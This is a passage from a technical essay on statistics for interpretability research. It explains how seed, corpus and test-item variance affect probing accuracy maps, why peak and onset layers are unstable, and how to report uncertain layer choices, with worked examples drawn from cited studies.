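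In the three-by-three example, this decision changes the width of the interval. If the researcher wants to know only the average accuracy on corpora A, B and C, differences between corpora don't add error, and seed noise alone gives an interval of 0.86 ± 0.008. Test-item noise widens it to about ± 0.03. If the conclusion is about the property in general, the interval is ± 0.12. All of these intervals can be correct, but the researcher has to state which claim the reported interval supports.

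With few levels per facet, the theory's coefficients can be too uncertain to use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares five language models on four safety benchmarks, using four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). It found a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for the differences between models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking of the models could be pure noise or fairly reliable.

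### Data resampling against initialisation

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared these sources of variance in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They studied five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis, and trained whole neural networks instead of probes. For each source of randomness in training, they ran 200 trainings that varied only that source. To vary the data, they drew bootstrap samples for training and tested on the examples left out.

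Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. The experiment varied each source alone and held the others at one arbitrary value, so it could not measure interactions. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the separate variances do not add up to the total.

This supports the expectation that data matter more than seeds, but it is weak evidence about new corpora. All the resampled sets came from the same dataset, so the experiment could not include the differences in wording, topic and labelling rules that another team's corpus would add. On the three classification tasks, the formula for test-item noise alone gave a spread close to the one observed, so most of the "data" variance was probably due to finite test sets.

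Bouthillier and colleagues also found that, even on the task where repeated training helped most, averaging up to 100 runs with different starting weights estimated average performance only as precisely as averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. They recommend varying as many sources as possible in every run, which is good for estimating the mean but gives only the total variance. Measuring how much of that variance comes from seeds still requires several runs with different seeds on the same corpus.

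### Three probe seeds and five generated datasets

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) came closer to a direct comparison for probes in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*. They wanted to know whether probes for grammatical structure rely on word meaning. Their program replaced the content words of real sentences with others that occur in the same grammatical position. The resulting nonce sentences were meaningless but grammatical, and kept the structure of the originals.

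For each of five languages, they trained three probes on real sentences, each with a different seed, and tested all three on the same five generated datasets of nonce sentences. This crossed design gave 15 scores per language for nonce sentences and three for the original ones. The table shows the percentage of words for which the probe found the correct grammatical head (the word it depends on), with the standard deviation after the ±.

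| Language | Original sentences | Nonce sentences | Rough standard deviation over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.5 ± 0.18 | 56.0 ± 0.18 | 0.00 |
| English | 73.0 ± 0.31 | 69.3 ± 0.35 | 0.16 |
| French | 75.5 ± 0.17 | 71.3 ± 0.33 | 0.28 |
| German | 83.3 ± 0.08 | 80.0 ± 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Russian | 74.8 ± 0.02 | 71.6 ± 0.15 | 0.15 |

The spread on original sentences comes only from the probe seeds, while the spread on nonce sentences comes from both seeds and datasets. The last column estimates the spread from datasets alone by subtracting the variance on original sentences from the variance on nonce sentences and taking the square root. This assumes that seeds add the same variance on both kinds of sentence, and the estimate is rough because there are only three seeds. By this estimate, datasets varied more than seeds in French and Russian, and less in the other three languages.

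Arps and colleagues concluded that neither source of variance has much effect and that one run is enough for their main experiments. This is reasonable for their comparison, because accuracy fell by 3.2 to 7.5 points from original to nonce sentences, at least ten times the standard deviation in every language. But the five datasets for each language came from the same sentences and the same program, so they differ only in the choice of replacement words. The drop on nonce sentences came from changing the kind of text. A corpus variance estimated from the five datasets would be far too small to predict how the probe would do on another kind of text.

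## What comparing the two variances shows about a probing map

If a linear probe has a weight penalty and training runs to the end, every seed leads to the same probe. Researchers often retrain probes with several seeds, find that the curves almost coincide, and conclude that the probing map is stable. For these probes, that agreement is no evidence for the map, because the curves would agree just as well if the labels in the corpus were random. The probes would then score near 50%, and every seed would give the same score on the same test texts.

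Probes trained with different seeds can differ when they have no penalty or training stops early, but agreement between them shows only that the result is stable on one corpus. In Kishore's simulated ratings, repeated runs agreed closely partly because each combination of language model and prompt ranked the texts in its own way every time. Similarly, the peculiarities of a corpus affect every probe trained on it, whatever the seed.

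Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured both kinds of agreement on real data. They fitted a direction in the activations of a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They compared the fitted directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.9999 over ten seeds with a fixed data split. It was 0.865 over five data splits with fixed starting weights, even though all the data came from one source.

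### Four combinations of seed and corpus variance

Whether a variance is low or high depends on the claim, so researchers should compare each standard deviation with the difference that their conclusion depends on. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.0005 over seeds and 0.0025 over corpora. The corpora account for 96% of the combined variance, but neither source matters if the claim is that one layer beats another by 0.10.

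| Seed variance | Corpus variance | What the researcher can claim | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The score holds for corpora of this kind | Look for a flaw that all the corpora share |
| Low | High | Each tested corpus has its own reliable score | Find out which difference between the corpora matters, and add corpora |
| High | Low | The average over seeds holds, but a single probe's score may not | Add a penalty or train longer, then average over seeds |
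| High | High | Very little | Fix the training, then measure the corpus variance again |

When both variances are low, every probe can still share the same error. Eldagla and colleagues found such an error in the published code of an earlier method. The code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists with brackets and quotation marks. The fitted model judged about 98% of unseen comparisons correctly because it could use the formatting to tell the answers apart. With the bug fixed, the figure was about 59%. Adding more seeds, or more corpora processed with the same code, could not have exposed the problem. Low corpus variance may also mean only that the corpora are too easy or nearly identical to each other.

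Low seed variance with high corpus variance is probably the usual result for well-trained linear probes. In that case, adding seeds would only give a more precise estimate of the seed variance, which is already small. Changing one feature of the corpus at a time, such as its topic or template, is more useful because it shows which features affect the score.

High seed variance with low corpus variance suggests a non-linear probe or unfinished training. With few seeds, however, the corpora may only appear to agree, because noise in each corpus mean can obscure a real corpus effect. Averaging over seeds doesn't help someone deploying a single probe as a monitor, so they need to select that probe on validation data or combine several probes.

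If both variances are high, it makes sense to reduce the variance from probe training first, because this takes fewer resources and makes the corpus effect easier to measure.

### Adding layers to the model

A map has a score for every layer, so the one-layer model needs more terms. Let A_lcs be the accuracy at layer l of a probe trained on corpus c with seed s:

A_lcs = μ + L_l + C_c + S_s(c) + LC_lc + LS_ls(c)

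L_l is the amount by which layer l is better or worse than average. C_c raises or lowers all layers on corpus c, and S_s(c) does the same for one seed on that corpus. The remaining terms are interactions. LC_lc is an effect of the corpus on one particular layer, and LS_ls(c) is an effect of the seed on one particular layer.

To see which terms can change the shape of the map, subtract the accuracy at layer k from the accuracy at layer l, for the same corpus and seed:

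A_lcs − A_kcs = (L_l − L_k) + (LC_lc − LC_kc) + (LS_ls(c) − LS_ks(c))

The terms C_c and S_s(c) have cancelled, so only the interactions can change which layer scores higher. A corpus that is harder by the same amount at every layer lowers the whole curve without changing the differences between layers.

Two pairs of invented corpora show the difference.

| Corpus | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Mean |
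|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A researcher who compared only mean accuracy would worry about corpora D and E, which have the same map even though their accuracies differ by 0.10 at every layer. The researcher would also overlook the difference between corpora F and G, which have the same mean accuracy but opposite maps.

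Analysing a single layer also can't show whether the corpus changes the level or the shape of the map. At layer 1, the scores are 0.10 apart in both pairs, so the estimated corpus variance is 0.005 in both. Averaging the maps of F and G doesn't help, because the result is a flat line at 0.75, which describes neither corpus.

The level does matter for an onset layer defined by a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the onset is at layer 2 on corpus D and at layer 1 on corpus E, although the maps have the same shape. Subtracting each corpus's mean would remove such differences, but the corpus variance of the mean would then be zero by construction, so it couldn't be cited as a sign of stability. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) leaves out one of its reliability coefficients because standardising the scores within each measuring instrument had already set the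 relevant variance to zero.

### A reliability coefficient for the map

If σ_L² is the variance of the layer effects and σ_LC² and σ_LS² are the variances of the interactions, the reliability of a map averaged over n_C corpora with n_S seeds each is

reliability = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_LC²/n_C + σ_LS²/(n_C n_S))

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* uses the same kind of coefficient for a model's profile of preferences, where it is the share of variance in the observed profile that a new sample of instruments and repetitions would reproduce. For a probing map, the coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between this study's average map and the average map from a repeat with new corpora and seeds. It is 1 for corpora D and E, and 0 for F and G because their layer averages are all equal.

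The coefficient also shows that close agreement between seeds does not guarantee agreement between corpora. In an invented example, σ_L² and σ_LC² are both 0.0025 and σ_LS² is 0.0001. Two maps from the same corpus with different seeds share the layer effects and the layer-by-corpus interaction, so their correlation is about 0.005/0.0051, or 0.98. Two maps from different corpora share only the layer effects, so their correlation is about 0.0025/0.0051, or 0.49. Averaging five seeds on one corpus would raise the reliability only from 0.49 to 0.50.

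This version ignores changes of level, so it suits comparisons between layers. For an onset threshold, the denominator should also include σ_C²/n_C and σ_S²/(n_C n_S). Kishore makes the same distinction between ranking texts and judging them against a cut-off. For a single rating, the coefficient was 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for a cut-off.

The coefficient treats layers as a random sample, but a model's layers are a fixed, ordered set, and σ_L² depends on which of them the researcher includes. Suppose that, in a 32-layer model, accuracy is 0.55 at each of the first eight layers and about 0.85 at the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.005 among those later layers. If the interaction between layer and corpus has a standard deviation of 0.02, the reliability for one corpus is about 0.98 over all 32 layers but about 0.06 over the last 24. Such results reliably show that the early layers are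 worse, but they give almost no information about which late layer is best.

Neighbouring layers are also correlated, since each layer adds to the same residual stream. A corpus that favours layer 12 will usually favour layer 13 too. If the interaction effects at two layers have a correlation of r, the variance of their difference across corpora is 2σ_LC²(1 − r). At r = 0.9, the standard deviation is about a third of what it would be for independent layers. Using a single σ_LC² therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between neighbouring layers and understate it in comparisons between distant ones. A researcher can avoid this by calculating the difference of interest, say layer 20 minus layer 10, on each corpus and reporting how it varies.

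Seeds on the same corpus usually share a test set, so test-item noise that affects some layers more than others looks like a layer-by-corpus interaction. A small number of corpora also gives only a rough estimate of σ_LC², which matters because such interactions can be large. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance.

### Stable accuracy with an unstable direction

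Researchers often use a probe's weights as well as its accuracy, for instance to steer a model or compare two concepts. The direction of the weights can change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B for six kinds of moral concern, such as harm and fairness. Each probe learned a direction from 32 pairs of one moral and one neutral sentence. To test whether a direction was stable, he drew 32 pairs from this set with replacement, retrained the probe, and calculated the cosine between the new and original directions. He repeated this 200 times per probe and called a direction stable if the mean cosine was above 0.8.

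At layers 6 to 15, all but one of the directions passed. At layers 0 to 5, mean cosines were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80, although the probes classified 88% to 100% of the test texts correctly. The accuracy map does not show this difference. With 64 training texts and 2,048 numbers per text, many different planes separate the two classes, so a probe's plane can change with little loss of accuracy. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, only 110 of 192 combinations of layer and moral concern passed.

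The threshold of 0.8 is a fairly lenient convention. If two retrained directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the original and deviate from it independently, their cosine with each other is only about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. By the usual logic of the bootstrap, directions trained on two fresh sets of 32 pairs from the same source would agree about as poorly.

The probe seed also affected the cosines between the six directions, which Reblitz-Richardson tracked through 37 checkpoints of the model's training. In a run without a fixed probe seed, the average cosine clustered around 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at regular intervals. Fixing the seed removed this pattern, while the accuracy curve was smooth in both runs. A fixed seed makes the checkpoints easier to compare, but a different seed might give different cosines.

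Using new corpora changed the directions more than resampling did. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the 7B model's moral directions from published vignettes by other researchers, and the cosines with the original directions were between 0.07 and 0.21. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, since there were only five vignettes per concern.

Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for the results of Eldagla and colleagues. They had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts, and took the difference of means as the direction for each concept. When they split one model's texts in half, the directions from the two halves had an average cosine of about 0.95. The directions from the two models' texts had an average cosine of 0.667. This cosine was 0.953 for creativity but −0.248 for repetition, where the two directions partly opposed each other.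 Both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Someone who had only split one model's texts in half would have considered the repetition direction reliable.

As with truth probes, two probes with a low cosine can still classify texts similarly. In simulations by Ying and colleagues, the ordinary cosine sometimes explained as little as 1% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while their covariance-weighted version always explained at least 95%. Correlating two probes' scores on the same test texts is therefore a better way to compare them as classifiers. The ordinary cosine is more relevant for adding a probe's direction to the activations or interpreting its angle with other directions.

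### Similar problems in circuit research

Researchers who look for circuits face much the same question. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard searched for circuits in three language models and measured how much the circuits they found overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

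A new dataset isn't always a harder test than a resample of the old one. Circuits from bootstrap resamples of one dataset had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. A new corpus could still change circuits more than a resample does, because these new datasets came from the same kind of generator as the original and so differed much less than two teams' corpora might. Bootstrap resamples are also noisier, because they repeat some examples and leave out over a third of the others.

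Circuits can also differ while performing about equally well. On one task, two analysis settings for the same Llama model gave circuits with error rates of 0.19 and 0.20 but an overlap of only 0.086, which amounts to three shared connections between circuits of 28 and 10. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report stability under resampling, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. That threshold doesn't transfer to cosines or probing maps, but reporting a resampling result next to each map would be easy, since probes take little compute to retrain.

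Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version, for example one with different wording or more names to keep track of. They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers. To decide which drops in faithfulness were meaningful, they estimated a noise floor for each version. They resampled the version's 200 test prompts twice, calculated the difference in the circuit's faithfulness between the two resamples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor was the 95th percentile of these differences, and the median floor across versions was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed only if the drop exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors.

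Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Some drops in faithfulness were far above the noise floor. For instance, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth item. Smaller drops are harder to interpret because the noise floor includes only the variation from the choice of test prompts. Rai and colleagues kept each circuit fixed when they estimated the noise floor, so their estimate leaves out how much the circuit would change if they searched again with other discovery prompts. The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that this change could be considerable.

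A probing study can use the same method, with accuracy in place of faithfulness. To get a fuller noise floor, the researcher would also resample the training texts and retrain the probe. Only a drop in accuracy larger than that floor would be evidence that the new corpus differs in kind.

Rai and colleagues also found a reason to be careful about merging corpora. They searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic questions and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic questions and 0.70 on the box questions, but the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. The mixed circuit consisted mostly of connections from the circuits found on each task separately. A circuit can therefore do well on merged data even when the two tasks use different mechanisms, and a single map from merged corpora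 could likewise combine two different maps.

### Are corpora a random sample?

A critic could object that this analysis treats corpora as random draws, when researchers choose them. They download well-known datasets or write a few of their own, and nobody can say what population these represent. On this view, σ_C² and σ_LC² describe the researcher's selection rather than the property.

The objection is correct about many studies, but ignoring corpus variance does not solve the problem. Brain-imaging research has the same difficulty with the pictures or words that participants see. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 randomly selected experiments and found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly called for generalizing beyond them. The standard analysis supports conclusions only about the exact stimuli used. Reanalysing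 existing data with stimuli as a random effect showed that the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most datasets.

Their simulations also show why more repetition can't compensate for too few stimuli. With moderate differences between stimuli, the corrected analysis reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Extra participants made the standard analysis's estimate appear more precise but provided no information about other stimuli. Extra probe training seeds on the same few corpora have the same effect.

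A researcher can answer the objection by restricting the claim to the named corpora. The corpora are then fixed, and σ_LC²/n_C counts as signal instead of error because the interaction is part of what the study describes. In Kishore's simulation, treating the three language models as fixed raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher value is legitimate if the researcher limits the claim to "on these three corpora" and does not extend it to the property in general. This value applies to the average map, so the report should also show each corpus's own map. With corpora F and G, the average map would be a flat line that fits neither corpus, even if it were estimated precisely.

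To make a broader claim, the researcher has to define the population of corpora. Kishore's advice for prompt wordings also works well for corpora. The labelling rule should stay fixed while features irrelevant to the property vary, and two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data. Versions that change the meaning of the label inflate the variance, while near-identical versions make it look too small. For a corpus of true and false statements, the researcher could list twenty topics, ten templates and four text generators, then draw combinations at random so that the corpora are a sample from a stated population.

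For their concept directions, Eldagla and colleagues similarly recommend either naming the model that wrote the texts and keeping it fixed, or averaging over several such models. Random sampling from a list still supports conclusions only about corpora the list could produce. If all four generators write in a similar style, or every template is a single short sentence, a map may be very stable across the whole list and still change on transcripts of real conversations.

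## Why peak and onset layers are less stable than accuracy

A researcher who has scanned several corpora usually reduces each map to a peak layer and an onset layer. Either one can shift by many layers between two maps whose accuracies differ by only a point or two, because a small error can change which layer has the highest accuracy or which one reaches the threshold first.

### Picking a winner on a plateau

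Suppose that probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 0.90, and that each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average accuracy across layers then has a standard deviation of only 0.01/√32, or about 0.002. But the highest of the 32 scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected peak accuracy is about 0.92. Every layer is equally likely to be the peak, so if a researcher repeated the measurements, the two peaks would be almost 11 layers apart on average.

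Even the layer with the highest true accuracy often doesn't get the highest score. If one layer had a true accuracy of 0.91 and the other 31 had 0.90, it would score highest only about 17% of the time. If its true accuracy were 0.93, it would score highest about 80% of the time.

In a real scan, the errors are correlated, because all probes share the same test texts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of r, the shared part moves the whole curve and only the rest affects the ranking. The expected excess at the peak shrinks to

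2.07 × 0.01 × √(1 − r)

At r = 0.75, that is 0.01 instead of 0.02, so the peak accuracy is less inflated. But if the layers are equally good, the choice of peak layer is as arbitrary as before.

The inflation also affects comparisons with a baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probes whether a model is about to refuse a question or make up an answer, and compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines that use only the prompt. Because 29 layers offer more chances of a lucky score than four baselines, Kazei expects a slightly positive margin even without any signal, and advises caution about margins within a couple of points of zero.

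### Crossing a threshold

An onset layer is unstable when accuracy rises slowly near the threshold. If accuracy rises by 0.02 per layer there, an error of 0.02 in accuracy moves the crossing by about one layer, but if it rises by only 0.002 per layer, the same error moves the crossing by about ten.

The errors don't average out either, because the onset is the first layer to reach the threshold, so one early layer with an overestimated accuracy can set it. In another invented example, ten early layers have a true accuracy of 0.58 and the threshold is 0.60. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance that at least one layer reaches the threshold is 21%. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it is 82%. A scan with fewer test texts has larger errors, so it tends to find an earlier onset, even in the same model.

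### Comparing two layers on the same texts

Since probes at different layers share their test texts, a researcher should compare them text by text. Let b be the number of texts that only the first probe classifies correctly, c the number that only the second classifies correctly, and m the total number of texts. For independent texts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

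Two layers can differ in accuracy even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a probe at layer 20 classifies 450 of 500 texts correctly, and a probe at layer 14 classifies 440 of the same texts correctly. Their intervals, 0.90 ± 0.026 and 0.88 ± 0.028, overlap widely. If only the layer 20 probe is right on 14 texts and only the layer 14 probe is right on 4, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points, and the 2-point lead is probably real. If those counts are instead 50 and 40, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the lead could easily be chance.

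If a study trains probes with several seeds, it should also pair the comparison by seed. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compares methods on identical test images and seeds. Its bootstrap first resamples the three seeds and then the images within each selected seed. The same procedure would work for comparing two layers.

### Onsets during the training of OLMo

In his study of how moral concepts emerge, Reblitz-Richardson measured onsets in training steps instead of layers. He used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. At each checkpoint he trained a probe on each of the 16 layers and averaged the accuracies. The onset is the first checkpoint at which this average reaches 0.70. It shows when in training a property becomes easy to decode, but it is still a threshold crossing and has the same weaknesses as an onset layer.

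He did this for four corpora of sentence pairs. The standard moral corpus swaps one morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The compositional moral corpus keeps the verb and changes a milder word that determines whether the act is wrong, as in lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The other two concern sentiment and grammatical correctness. For each corpus, he also measured how well a classifier could predict the labels from the words alone.

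| Corpus | Onset (training step) | Accuracy from words alone | Average probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.769 |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 0.59 | 0.774 |

Onset came earlier when the labels were easier to predict from the words. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that onset timing alone cannot separate learning moral meaning from vocabulary difficulty. With only four corpora, two orderings would match perfectly by chance once in 24 times. The spread from 1,000 to 6,000 steps is also not a corpus variance as defined earlier, because the corpora represent at least three different properties. Only the two moral corpora could count as measures of the same property, and their onsets are 4,000 steps apart.

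Repeating the compositional scan with four seeds gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The averaged curve crosses the threshold at step 5,000, where the mean accuracy is 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.025 across seeds. Because this curve rises slowly, differences of a few accuracy points moved the onset by 3,000 steps. The standard moral and sentiment curves reach their plateaus within about 1,000 steps of the onset, so differences of that size would probably move their onsets much less.

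The differences among these four onsets reflect the train/test split as well as the randomness of probe training. The seed set the split in all four runs, and in the three added runs it also set the probe's starting weights. In the original run, the starting weights were random but not controlled. With 80 test sentences, the formula for test-item noise gives a standard deviation of about 5 points at a single layer with 70% accuracy, so the choice of test sentences could account for the whole spread in onsets.

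The order of the compositional and grammar onsets is also unsettled. With two of the seeds, the compositional onset is at step 7,000, later than the grammar onset at step 6,000, which comes from a single seed.

Reblitz-Richardson's main evidence for compositional encoding is a transfer test that doesn't depend on estimating an onset. He trained a probe on three of the corpus's four sentence constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the words that determine the label with the other three. On the fully trained model, the probe's accuracy was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a classifier that used only the words. He also measured transfer accuracy at 37 checkpoints, and it had passed 0.70 by step 3,000, so measuring the same encoding this way gives an earlier onset.

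### When many layers are nearly perfect

Reblitz-Richardson also scanned the larger OLMo-3 7B with the standard moral corpus. By the middle of training, many of its 32 layers had an accuracy of about 1.0. The peak was at layer 19 at one checkpoint and at layer 10 at the last. The peak layer was also unstable across probe seeds, so he describes it only as in the middle of the network. When several layers tie for the highest score, the peak depends on how the software breaks ties, and many programs return the first tied layer.

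The unstable peak also affects another comparison in the same study. Interventions on the final model had the strongest effect on its output at layer 0, ten layers before the probing peak. Reblitz-Richardson presents this gap as exploratory. It could mean that the model stores moral information in one place and uses it in another, but the probing peak had itself moved by nine layers between checkpoints.

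When the 1B model was probed for compositional moral meaning, accuracy stayed well below 1, and the best layer settled between 8 and 10 for the rest of the observed training. A harder corpus can therefore give a more stable peak layer.

Another option is to use a measure that still varies when accuracy no longer does. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed a probe's accuracy below 0.60. At step 36,000, late layers of the 1B model tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, although accuracy was high throughout. Most of this difference arose because activations are about eight times as large in late layers. When he scaled the noise to the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about two, and at 8 of 37 checkpoints the late layers no longer ranked above the middle and early ones. A more sensitive measure can therefore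 create a false peak if it also depends on something else that changes with depth.

### Choosing the layer on test data

A researcher who picks the layer with the highest test score and then reports that score uses the same errors both to choose the layer and to evaluate it. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much this adds to the reported score. Their models process recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models. They placed a linear probe at every internal stage of six models, each in a pretrained version and an untrained version with random weights. With three datasets, this made 36 combinations.

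For each combination they compared two ways of choosing the stage. One takes the highest test score. The other takes the stage ŝ with the highest score on separate validation data, and reports that stage's test score. With M for the score, the difference is

selection penalty = max_s M_s(test) − M_ŝ(test)

Choosing on validation data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. The scores are accuracies for the four-way motor imagery dataset and AUROCs for the other two. The table breaks down the drop by dataset, with averages calculated from the published values for each dataset's 12 combinations.

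| Dataset | Test recordings | Average penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Motor imagery, four classes | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Motor imagery, two classes | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Most of the average comes from the Alzheimer's dataset. Its 159 test recordings come from four people, and each person's recordings all have the same label, so the effective sample is much smaller than 159.

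The penalty cannot be negative, because no stage can beat the highest test score. It overstates the bias, since the validation data may have picked a stage that really is worse. If the validation and test data are comparable, the true score of the best stage lies, on average, between the two reported values.

Selecting the peak on test data rather than validation data also changed conclusions about whether a middle layer is better than the output layer. Under test selection, the selected layer can never score below the output layer on the test data, because the output layer is one of the candidates. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the selected layer beat the output layer under test selection but was more than 0.01 worse under validation selection. For the LuMamba model on the Alzheimer's data, the selected layer's score relative to the output layer went from +0.006 under test selection to −0.139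 under validation selection.

Some middle peaks remained, with an earlier stage still better than the output in 11 combinations. The largest gap, 0.202, was in a model that Jeon and colleagues had built themselves. The untrained version of that model had nearly the same gap, 0.183, so the peak reflects the architecture and not what the model learned.

Choosing a layer on separate validation data removes the bias in its test score but doesn't make the peak's location more certain. In the example with 32 equal layers, the chosen layer would have the correct expected test accuracy, 0.90, but the choice would still be arbitrary. Jeon and colleagues saw a similar problem with the model LUNA. Nearly tied validation scores led to the selection of different stages in two runs, and the apparent benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one and 0.104 in the other.

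### Two models with the same peak

A peak layer shared by two models may not be a general finding. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. AUROC peaked at layer 23 in two Qwen3 models, reaching 0.726 (95% interval 0.708 to 0.745) in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.712 (0.693 to 0.730) in the 8-billion-parameter model.

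In both models, however, the peak lies on a broad plateau, and the interval for its score overlaps those of most neighbouring layers. These intervals come from resampling the reasoning texts separately for each layer, so a paired comparison might still reveal a difference between layers. The study has only one measurement per model, with no repeats using other seeds. Another measure, which estimates how much usable information the activations contain, peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one. The results support placing a probe in the upper-middle layers, but they don't show that layer 23 has a special role.

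Subhnil and colleagues only needed a good place to read the activations. They used layers 23 and 24 together and chose them using labels for the final answer, not labels for the kinds of failure they wanted to study later.

### Repeating the selection for every seed

If a researcher picks the layer once and varies the seed at that layer, the spread over seeds leaves out the uncertainty in choosing the layer. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose the layer again for each seed. They tested RAPTOR, a logistic regression probe with a weight penalty tuned on validation data, and four other methods on six models and six datasets. Each of the five seeds set a different split of the texts into about 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test.

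One comparison of probing methods, which included RAPTOR, selected the layer with the highest validation accuracy for each method and seed, breaking ties in favor of the lowest layer. It reported test accuracy at that layer and the average accuracy over all layers. For RAPTOR on the three Qwen models, the standard deviation over seeds averaged 0.69 points at the selected layer and 0.43 points for the layer average. Accuracy at the selected layer varied by less than one point in most cases. This accuracy can be quite reproducible even if the selected layer changes, because all the candidate layers on a plateau have about the same accuracy.

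*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise repeats its layer selection for every model, dataset and seed. Studies that do this already have the list of layers that the procedure chose, which is a more informative result.

### Reporting an uncertain peak

Separate 95% intervals for each layer are not enough to locate a peak. If 32 layers had independent errors, all 32 intervals would contain their true values only about 19% of the time. The intervals also don't account for choosing the peak layer because it scored highest. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call external tools, acknowledges this limitation in its own results.

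A simultaneous confidence band aims to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. To construct one, the researcher can resample the test texts many times, using the same draw for every layer and keeping matched texts together. For each draw, they calculate how far each layer's accuracy moves from its original value, divide by that layer's standard error, and record the largest absolute value over all layers. If q is the 95th percentile of these maxima, the band is

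A_l ± q × SE_l

If the errors are normally distributed, q is at most about 3.2 for 32 layers, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. It is smaller when the layers' errors are correlated.

The band also gives a range of plausible onsets, from the first layer whose upper limit reaches the threshold to the first layer whose lower limit does. If the band contains the whole true curve, the true onset lies in this range.

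For the peak, the researcher can report the set of layers that the data cannot distinguish from the best one. Layer l stays in the set if no other layer k beats it clearly:

A_k − A_l ≤ q′ × SE_kl for every k

SE_kl is the standard error of the paired difference, and q′ comes from the same resampling, with the maximum taken over all pairs of layers. The set contains the true best layer about 95% of the time.

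Kazei uses a simpler version, the range of layers whose scores are within one standard deviation of the peak score. For predicting correct answers to 153 obscure questions, this range covers nearly the whole network, so he draws no conclusion about depth from that peak. The range is wide partly because he uses the standard deviation over five cross-validation folds, which is about 2.2 times the usual standard error.

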